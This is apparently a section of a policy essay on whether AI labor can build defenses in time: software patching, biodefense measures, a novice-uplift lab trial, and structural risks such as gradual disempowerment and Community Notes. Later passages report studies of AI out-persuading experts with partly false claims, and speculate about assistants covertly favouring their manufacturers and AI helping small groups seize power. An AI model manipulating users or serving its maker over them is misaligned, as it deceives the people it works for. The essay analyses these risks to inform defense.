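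Many failures also happen in parts of a system that no one would think to prove correct. In April 2025, the Indian company eMudhra made the secret keys behind some of its website certificates. According to Hackaday, a secure device generated the keys correctly, but the company's own script damaged them during a transfer, and one became the number 4. Proving the device correct would not have prevented the damage, and the weak certificates passed two rounds of audits.

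Buterin's first exception, the difficulty of stating human intentions, is harder to remove. A payment system can be proven to pay only invoices that a manager has approved, and still pay a forged invoice that the manager approved by mistake. Formal verification is most promising for small, stable components with a clear purpose, such as encryption code or the software that isolates programs from one another. For other software, AI can write tests from specifications, which takes less work than formal verification. Trail of Bits had OpenAI's models do this with projects' published specifications, and the tests exposed notable differences between what the software should do and what it did.

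### Whether the balance ever changes

Some people doubt that AI will shift the balance between attackers and defenders much. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, and the internet lets attackers reach almost every machine, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor brought down the digital economy. The doubters see the same stability in war, where the death rate per person shows no clear trend from 1400 to 2013 despite gunpowder, tanks and aircraft. One possible reason is that most attackers also have to defend themselves, so a technology that favors attack or defense helps them in one role and hurts them in the other.

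Critics reply that war deaths are a bad measure, because politics and medicine affect them as much as weapons do. Cannon made many castles obsolete, and machine guns later made trenches very hard to capture, so technology has shifted the balance between attack and defense in particular kinds of fighting. The argument about attackers defending themselves also applies better to governments than to a criminal with a laptop, who has little to protect.

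The record in computing is more convincing, but it covers a period when people on both sides found flaws, wrote attacks and installed updates at human speed. A delay that AI can't shorten may have mattered little then but could matter a great deal once AI speeds up the rest of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 60 days to turn a patch into an attack. An organization needs 10 days for the technical work of updating and another 20 to get approvals and wait for a convenient time to restart its machines, so it finishes 30 days before the attack is ready. If AI makes both sides' technical work ten times as fast, the attack takes 6 days and the update takes 21, leaving the organization exposed for 15 days. It could close most of that gap only by shortening the 20 days spent on approvals and waiting.

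## Whether biological defenses can be in place in time

In biological defense, the steps that AI can't speed up take a far larger share of the total time than in software. Vaccines are an extreme case. Scientists can design one within a day of reading a new virus's genome, as Esvelt pointed out in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). American and G7 plans still allow 100 days to produce it because people have to test, approve and manufacture it, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would save at most one of those days.

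Even 100 days may be too long to wait for a defense. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa sequenced the omicron variant of Covid. Within 100 days it had infected a quarter of the population of the United States and as much as half of Europe's.

Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wants governments to delay attackers by keeping dangerous knowledge and materials from them, to detect new outbreaks early, and to defend people by preventing infection without relying on medicine. Most of the equipment for detection and defense would work against any airborne pathogen, so people can build it before they know what the threat is.

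### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A careful supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it finds out who the customer is and what the DNA is for. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says his company runs these checks, but a supplier that skips them may win the order.

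AI labor could improve the screening of DNA orders. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the databases. A better screening program would predict what a sequence does as well as compare it with known ones. Most of this work happens on computers, and testers can measure how many dangerous orders a program catches and how many harmless ones it wrongly stops.

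Getting every supplier to use such a program takes much longer. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, those suppliers must check customers, report suspicious orders and use a screening program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. The policy also covers machines that print DNA in laboratories, which will have to refuse any job that a verified program hasn't authorized. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

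The policy came 15 months after the deadline in the executive order that called for it, and it won't take full effect until October 2027. Better software probably wouldn't have shortened that delay much. Even when the policy is in full effect, it won't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

A Senate bill from January 2026 would have the Commerce Department require screening by suppliers generally (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine it with a House bill early in the session that starts in January 2027, and to give the department a year to write the rules. On that schedule, binding rules for the whole American market would arrive around early 2028. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the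 European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers.

Screening by only some suppliers leaves a large gap. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. The targets are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders, and for 90 percent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screened and nine-tenths of those caught a particular dangerous order, 28 percent of all suppliers would still fill it. Monrad and her colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers from being able to tell which suppliers those are. An attacker who had to guess would have a 72 percent chance of failing at the first supplier, which might also report him. Esvelt estimates that screening can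 cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold if every supplier screens securely.

### Noticing an outbreak early

PCR, the usual laboratory test for a virus, finds only sequences the tester already knows to look for. Untargeted sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater from an aircraft. Analysts can then look for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common, even if nobody has seen it before.

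Esvelt estimates that a system able to catch every exponentially spreading biological threat would cost a couple of billion dollars a year. A system that covered only commercial air travelers might cost hundreds of millions, or even tens of millions.

AI labor is suited to analyzing the genetic sequences found in wastewater. Most come from harmless microbes, and somebody has to decide which unfamiliar ones deserve attention. OpenAI lists this sort of sequencing among the possible uses of its models in biodefense. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the startup Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. AI can't collect the wastewater, supply the sequencing machines or get an airport's permission to take samples.

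If cases double every week, health officials who spot an outbreak three weeks sooner start with one-eighth as many cases. But early detection helps only if they can act on it, for example by handing out protective equipment they already own.

### Cleaning the air

Clean air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Aircraft replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour when the ventilation is running, and passengers were considerably safer from Covid there than in other indoor spaces. Bringing ordinary buildings up to that standard is expensive and often noisy.

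Far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometers, is a possible alternative. It kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces but, unlike ordinary germicidal light, doesn't get through the outermost layer of human skin and eyes. In 2022 the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, so a school with 5,000 square meters of floor would have paid $500,000 to $1 million a year.

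Esvelt hopes employers will pay for the lamps to reduce sick leave. He puts the cost of common infectious diseases in the United States at about $2,000 per worker in 2017. If each worker has 10 square meters, infections cost $20,000 a year per 100 square meters of office. At 2022 prices, the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of that cost to pay for themselves. Light-emitting diodes (LEDs) could be much cheaper, but their efficiency at these wavelengths had to rise at least fiftyfold. AI labor could help with that engineering problem.

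Safety research on the lamps may take longer. In 2022 an American professional body allowed a daily skin dose of 478 millijoules per square centimeter, while the international limit was 23. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules eliminates about 90 percent of the pathogens it reaches. Spread over an eight-hour day, the American limit would allow that dose every one to two minutes, and the international limit only every 21 to 42 minutes. The lamps could be a strong defense under the American limit but might add little to good ventilation under the international one.

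Settling the question requires experiments on animals and human volunteers, including studies of long-term exposure. Researchers also need to know whether the lamps stop people from infecting one another, which nobody had tested in human populations when Esvelt wrote. He proposed installing the lamps at many sites belonging to one organization, turning them on at a random half, and testing the occupants for infections for a year. AI could help plan the trial and analyze the results, but it would still take a year to run.

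In July 2025 Buterin described air filtering, ultraviolet light and rapid detection of unknown viruses as "technologies under development". He hoped that a very powerful AI would install them quickly, but that would not help in the early period, when electricians will still have to install the lamps.

### Protecting essential workers

Society can survive a very deadly pandemic if the people who provide food, water, power, policing and health care can keep working. Esvelt wants them to have powered respirators, which use a battery-driven pump to supply filtered air to a mask. He calculates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might breathe in as many as 10,000 infectious units, and that a respirator in perfect condition would reduce this to between one and six.

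He thinks a suitable design probably needs no fundamental advance. It has to be comfortable enough to wear for a whole shift, leave most of the face visible, and work even when the wearer puts it on badly. AI could suggest designs and materials, but people would have to test the prototypes by wearing them.

The stockpile needs to cover only a small part of the population. Esvelt counts just over 10 percent of Americans as essential in the strict sense, and he budgets for one person in seven, at less than $300 each. In the United States, that would cover about 49 million people and cost at most $15 billion. In June 2026, Zaremba listed protective equipment and indoor air cleaning among the technologies the OpenAI Foundation wants to strengthen. At $15 billion, the stockpile would cost more than a hundred times the foundation's $130 million in resilience grants. Esvelt thinks governments may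 be the only buyers that can afford enough.

A government can buy respirators centrally and store them in a warehouse, which is more practical than cleaning the air in millions of separate buildings. But officials have to identify in advance the workers who will receive them and be able to deliver them within days of a warning.

### Preparing vaccines and drugs

Designing a vaccine takes so little of the 100 days that AI labor is more useful before an outbreak. It could help develop vaccines against whole families of viruses, so that researchers could do some of the testing in advance. Esvelt favors stockpiling such vaccines but doesn't rely on them, because there is still no HIV vaccine and a determined attacker might find a way around known medicines.

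The rest of the preparation is mostly physical and administrative. Esvelt recommends building vaccine factories around the world and planning trials that can start as soon as an outbreak does. Once a trial starts, researchers have to wait to see who gets sick, and faster data analysis doesn't shorten that wait.

### What Buterin's numbers require

Buterin thinks several partial defenses could together stop a pandemic. In *My response to AI 2027*, he supposes that better air quality reduces transmission by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine of infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it by a factor of 18, near the top of his range of 10 to 20. He says this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles.

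A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction lowers this to between 0.67 and 1.0. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person, so Buterin's claim is just about right, although at the top of the range the outbreak would hold steady. With only a tenfold reduction, each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others and measles would keep spreading.

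These figures assume that the defenses apply to all transmission. If they apply to only a share *c* of it, and each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, that number falls to *R* × (1 − *c* + *c*/18). For a disease with an *R* of 3, *c* must be at least about 71 percent to stop the outbreak from growing. The table gives the necessary share for other scenarios.

| People each case would otherwise infect | Tenfold reduction | 18-fold reduction | 20-fold reduction |
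| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 74% | 71% | 70% |
| 6 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| 12 | Not enough at any coverage | 97% | 96% |
| 18 | Not enough at any coverage | 100% | 99% |

For the less contagious disease, coverage matters much more than the strength of the defenses. Doubling the reduction from 10-fold to 20-fold lowers the necessary coverage only from 74 to 70 percent. More research into better filters would therefore achieve less than installing adequate ones in more places. The filters also have to be where people infect each other, so putting them in 71 percent of buildings won't be enough if most infections happen in the rest.

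Buterin's multiplication also assumes that each defense works equally well on whatever transmission the others leave. This is doubtful because clean air and quarantine both mainly prevent infections outside the home. Suppose 20 percent of transmission happens in homes without filters, where quarantined people still infect their families. Clean air alone could cut total transmission to a quarter by reducing the other 80 percent to 5 percent of the original total, and quarantine alone could cut it to a third by reducing the 80 percent to about 13 percent. Together they would leave the 20 percent at home and slightly less than 1 percent elsewhere, which is about a 4.8-fold reduction instead of 12-fold. Adding the immune boost would make it 7.2-fold. That is too little for measles, but enough for a disease with an *R* of 3 if the defenses cover about 77 percent of transmission.

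The measures may also reach the same people. If each of the three independently applied to half of all transmission, an *R* of 3 would fall to about 1.04. If all three applied to the same half, it would fall only to 1.58. Wealthy offices and careful people are likely to adopt several defenses together, so without public funding the result would probably be closer to the second case.

Each factor is also uncertain. Quarantine has to prevent two-thirds of infections to reduce transmission threefold. If 80 percent of transmission would happen after the test gives its warning, and the people who would cause 80 percent of that transmission isolate completely, quarantine prevents 64 percent of infections, slightly less than Buterin assumes. As for clean air, Esvelt thinks even lamps in every building would probably fail to contain a new pathogen as contagious as measles, because people could still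 infect each other during conversation.

Defenses that fail to stop an outbreak can still greatly slow it. If each case infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, compared with about 58 if each infects 1.5 others. A country that halved transmission would have much more time to deliver respirators and make a vaccine, so partial coverage is still worth paying for.

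### How much AI helps attackers

Whether the defenses will be ready in time also depends on how soon AI makes biological attacks easier. By early 2025, AI systems were doing very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the researchers who later studied the risk in a laboratory. But a high score doesn't show that a model can help a beginner do laboratory work.

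*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that kind of help. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the others to use only the internet. The models had their safety classifiers turned off.

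Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly on any of them, and generally got further through the procedures. In an analysis added afterward, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model.

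The trial shows that mid-2025 models didn't turn most beginners into capable virologists, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written by the team behind the trial, says so few people finished that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 percent, above the other group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

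A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, and combine the tasks into one project, none of which the trial required. This makes it hard to estimate the level of danger from the participants' success rate.

Newer models may help beginners more. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Since bad advice was part of the problem, along with poor manual skill, models that make fewer mistakes could be more useful, as could people who are better at questioning them. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't suitable as a worst-case estimate.

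The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps people who already have training. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that about 30,000 people with doctorates had the laboratory skills to assemble some viruses. He thought the world's main protection was that nobody had yet identified a virus likely to start a new pandemic. An AI that helped a few of those people with research could matter more than one that helped thousands of beginners with laboratory technique.

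AI companies' own risk thresholds don't settle the question either. OpenAI already rates some of its models as highly capable in biology, and says in its biodefense plan that its evaluations show advanced models can meaningfully assist biology work. Such thresholds classify what a model can do, but the danger also depends on whether the safeguards hold, who can get the materials, and how many people want to cause a pandemic. A company can keep the risk low through strict controls even after a model crosses a threshold, and a judgment that one model falls below it doesn't cover the next model or one from another developer.

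Before AI could help, undergraduates and others with moderate skills typically took five years to reproduce an advance from a leading biology laboratory, and high school students took 12 to 13 years, according to research Esvelt cites. That would be a far longer adaptation buffer than the four to seven months in hacking. The trial suggests that mid-2025 AI hadn't shortened it dramatically for beginners, but nobody has measured how much today's models shorten it.

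### What to give AI and what to build now

The best early uses of AI labor in biodefense are screening programs for DNA orders and software that finds new pathogens in sequencing data. Both are mostly computer work, people can test the results against known examples, and developers can update the software cheaply. AI can also help design cheaper ultraviolet LEDs, more comfortable respirators and vaccines for whole virus families, but these designs then need physical testing.

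Governments and foundations should start the slow work without waiting for AI. They should fund ultraviolet safety studies, sampling at airports, respirator production lines, better ventilation and vaccine factories, and governments should pass laws requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders. Suppose a safety study takes a year, new exposure limits take another, and installing lamps takes three. Starting a year late would delay the whole program by a year, even if AI designed a perfect lamp in the meantime. Waiting would make sense only if AI were likely to change what people should build. A better respirator might make an existing stockpile second-rate, but the old ones would still filter air.

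If the early window lasts only a year or two, most buildings won't have better air by the end of it. A respirator stockpile for essential workers, sequencing at major airports, and verified screening for federally funded laboratories are more realistic goals. The first two would cost perhaps $15 billion and a few hundred million dollars a year, but would use very little of the computing time that alignment researchers want. A government can therefore start on them whether it expects misuse or misaligned AI to become dangerous first.

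## Whether tools can protect against disruption that has no attacker

A respirator protects a person by blocking a virus. Structural risk, the harm from AI changing incentives, power or institutions, often involves nothing that a tool could block. Suppose every company in a country replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so. Nobody has broken a law, and each AI does what its owner wants, but fewer people in the country have work that anyone needs. A defender would have nothing to detect or patch, and the companies best able to build protective tools might gain from the change.

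### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but the institutions' dependence on human work may matter more. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending, funded mostly by wages, makes up about 70 percent. A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to educate them, and it can't demand too much of its soldiers and officials, because they can refuse orders.

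If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and the government gets its tax revenue from AI profits and has automated police that don't refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their say in government. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

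This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions, so alignment research that makes each system obey its owner would not prevent it. The obvious remedies can also recreate the problem in another form. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people will rely on a government that no longer needs them, instead of on employers. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

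In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) start from the same incentive but are more hopeful. They take the name from the "resource curse", in which governments that get rich from natural resources neglect their people. They call the three parts of their remedy avert, diffuse and democratize.

"Avert" means building the kinds of defenses that Buterin and Bernardi's group both recommend. Like Buterin, Drago and Laine want these defenses partly because fear of a catastrophe could lead people to hand over too much power. Their specific concern is that people would put all advanced AI under central control. A pathogen detector can therefore reduce structural risk too. "Diffuse" means spreading AI that makes human workers more productive and that many people own. "Democratize" means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve.

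Both accounts probably overstate how closely power follows economic usefulness. Rich democracies look after retired people, who mostly don't work, although they vote and live among workers who expect to retire. Norway has grown rich on oil without neglecting its citizens, but it was a democracy before it found oil. These examples suggest that good institutions can resist the pressure to neglect people whose work isn't needed, if they are in place before it begins. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which a war or a political backlash could disrupt.

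Drago and Laine expected people to have at least a few years. On the trend they cited in April 2025, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80 percent of the time. Progress has since sped up, so the time available is probably shorter.

### Correcting false posts

People can't resist a change they don't understand, and this is the argument for tools that improve public information. The best-studied of these tools is Community Notes, the correction system on X that Buterin favors. Volunteers write notes and rate them, and the ratings determine which notes appear.

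In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) compared posts that received a public note with similar posts that didn't, using data from October 2022 to June 2024. Notes cut later reposts by 61.2 percent but total reposts by only 14.9 percent, because most sharing happened before the notes appeared. Half of a typical post's reposts over 36 hours came within the first 6.25 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. The researchers estimated that showing every note two hours after the post would have cut total reposts by 52.3 percent.

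Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, got similar results with a different method. They compared each of 6,757 posts that had public notes with an artificial comparison built from posts whose proposed notes never appeared. Notes reduced reposts by 46.1 percent after they appeared, and by 11.6 percent over a post's full lifespan. Only about 17 percent of posts with a proposed note got a public one. If these were shared as widely as the other posts, notes prevented about 2 percent of reposts across all posts with a proposed note.

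AI has since taken over much of the writing. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a three-month test in which an AI published 1,614 notes. Raters across the political spectrum judged them more favorably than human notes on the same posts. X's own staff report a larger effect in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), where they credit AI writers with helping to raise the number of notes shown each day by 86 percent since September 2025.

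Writing notes faster would remove only part of the delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that health-related posts waited a median of 10.4 hours for a first note, which then waited another 7.2 hours for a verdict. Even if AI wrote the note instantly, the wait for a verdict would be longer than a typical post takes to get half its reposts. About 88 percent of the health notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. AI can save volunteers time by withdrawing weak notes early, as X's system does, but volunteers still have to read and judge the rest.

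Notes also don't seem to change the habits of people who post false claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared authors whose posts received public notes with similar authors whose notes stayed hidden, and found no detectable improvement. A correction system can do little about gradual disempowerment if the claims that drive it are true, and a company that says its AI is cheaper than its staff may well be right.

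### Helping groups agree and keep agreements

AI has also helped small groups find common ground. In an experiment published in 2024, participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and a system called the Habermas Machine drafted statements that the whole group might accept. One language model wrote the candidates, and another predicted which ones people would endorse. Participants criticized the result, and the system revised it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that over 56 percent of participants preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators.

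*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups also became less divided. The system at first gave majority and minority views proportionate weight, but after the criticism it tended to give minority views too much.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British population. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes three weekly one-hour sessions, in which groups of four or five spent about 15 minutes on each question. The groups heard no expert testimony, and nobody had to act on what they agreed on. The experiment therefore shows that AI can help strangers write a statement they like, which is much easier than getting a company to give up profits.

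Human attention limits this tool as well. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That saves time, but a discussion people didn't attend may be less likely to change their minds.

The case for AI forecasters and treaty inspectors rests more on proposed designs than on results. A forecaster earns trust by being right about questions that are settled soon, but the loss of human influence might take decades and have no agreed measure. Good forecasts of next year's unemployment would be only weak evidence that the same system could predict whether elections will still matter in 2045. Drago and Laine suggest an AI auditor much like Forethought's treaty inspector, but it is also a proposal, and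 it would need a way to detect records that a party had left out.

### AI that out-argues experts

The same technology can change people's minds in ways that would be hard for a public correction system to catch. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford first released in June 2026, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare.

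| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | Additional shift caused by AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even after 43 of the debaters were coached by practicing against the AI and studying what it would have said, it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person.

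The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

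In a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and a campaign would struggle to get that much attention from most voters.

Still, the comparison with Community Notes is discouraging, because volunteers need hours to judge one public claim, while an AI can make dozens in a private conversation that no volunteer sees. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. They also see possible benefits, since cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with rich ones, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

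The fading of persuasion's effects also matters for how institutions should use AI. Drago and Laine want faster legislatures, and Kulveit's group wants faster democratic processes, so that governments can keep up with AI. But a system that turned public opinion into policy within a week would reflect most of a persuasion campaign's effect, while one that waited several months and asked the public again would reflect much less. Speed makes more sense for courts that enforce existing rights than for votes that change them.

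### When coordination helps the wrong people

The main objection to coordination tools, which Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt raise themselves, is that small groups could use them to seize power or lock in choices too early. The danger is serious because the difficulty of coordinating currently protects the public. Plotters have to trust one another and need many people to carry out their orders.

Suppose a coup needs 1,000 participants, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it. The coup has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI replaces all but 20 of the participants, that chance rises to 82 percent. A tool that made promises binding could then help the remaining 20 trust each other. Davidson hopes that plotting AIs would doubt one another's promises, but this depends on nobody having such a tool.

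A small group would also find the tools easier to use. Twenty executives can adopt a new negotiating system in an afternoon, while 20 million workers would first have to learn about it and agree on what to ask for. Giving everyone the same software at the same time could therefore make power more unequal.

Governments acting in good faith could still lock in an unfair choice. They might agree on how to divide the income from AI and have software enforce the agreement. If the division turned out to be unfair, the people it harmed would have to persuade the beneficiaries to switch the enforcement off. An expiry date would help, as long as the beneficiaries couldn't cancel it.

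### Openness, local ownership and loyal assistants

Openness is one response to the fear of concentrated power. X publishes the algorithm and data behind Community Notes, and anyone can apply to run an AI writer. Miller and colleagues say X's own writer follows the same rules as the others, yet it produced 52 percent of the notes that appeared publicly in June 2026. Of 65 accounts that tried to qualify as AI writers, only 19 were still active. Human raters still decide which notes appear, which is a check on the company. But X owns the system and can change its rules, and openness only lets outsiders notice and object.

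Drago and Laine rely more on local ownership. They want small businesses to train AI on their own knowledge, keep control of their data and run models on their own machines. A baker who owns the AI that runs her shop keeps the earnings and doesn't have to rent it at whatever price a supplier sets.

Whether local AI can compete depends on how much more a business earns by using a better model. A baker who uses a local model can survive if one costing ten times as much makes only slightly better decisions about bread, but not if the more expensive model lets a chain undercut her everywhere. Drago and Laine say they know of no general argument that settles this. They also admit that making people more productive is a temporary fix and that local ownership does little for people who have nothing to invest.

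Their longer-term proposal is an AI assistant loyal to one person. Each person's AI would earn money using that person's judgment and local knowledge, and the state would tax the person. This addresses the incentive problem because the government would still depend on taxing its citizens' incomes. But once the AI no longer needed its owner's judgment, a company could run the same system without them and keep the money. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets, but a company could still own the AI, so the assistant's economic value to its user would then depend on law.

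Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. A delegate can make sure officials hear its client, but it can't give the client anything to bargain with. Workers can win higher pay because employers need them to come to work. If employers didn't need them, even an excellent negotiator could do little to raise their pay.

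A personal AI's loyalty is also hard to verify. Buterin counts on personal AI to keep one system from controlling what people believe, but Hackenburg's participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information, so a user might not notice an assistant that favored its manufacturer. Hackenburg's experiments gave participants no assistant of their own, so they don't show how much protection a loyal one would provide. A follow-up experiment that gave them one would be fairly cheap to run.

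### What needs law, taxes or bargaining

Technology can help with most structural harms, but many of the decisive steps are political. The remedies in this table come mainly from Drago and Laine and from Kulveit's group.

| Harm | What AI research labor could supply | What needs a political decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People lose their wages to AI | Tools that keep workers useful for longer | Taxes on AI income, public stakes in automated companies |
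| Institutions hand important decisions to AI | Explanations people can follow, measures of how much AI decides | Laws requiring human oversight |
| Companies use AI wealth to shape the rules | Software that tracks lobbying | Campaign finance and anti-corruption laws |
| Countries that keep people in charge fall behind | Better inspection tools | International agreements |

The political remedies have weaknesses too. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose by following a rule, the more reason they have to evade it. Public payments leave people relying on the state's goodwill. A constitutional right to an income would be safer than a yearly budget decision, but it still needs courts that can make the government pay.

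People should therefore bargain for these protections while employers and governments still need workers and voters. A strike works only while the strikers' absence costs somebody money. AI labor can draft a tax law or estimate its effects in a day, but it can't supply the votes to pass it. Waiting for better tools could use up the period when voters and workers have the most influence.

Structural risk is therefore a weak reason to move large amounts of computing time away from alignment. The useful research is fairly modest: better measures of human influence, tests of loyal assistants, and ways to help volunteers get more done. Some of it, such as testing loyal assistants, is also alignment research. The larger need is for organizers, legislators and judges, few of whom would otherwise be checking AI experiments.

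The plan could also worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people and companies stop investing in human skills once they expect AI to replace them. A laboratory that has AI do most of its research has less reason to train young scientists, and in a few years it may have nobody who can tell whether the defenses work. Paying to train them anyway would use very little computing time.
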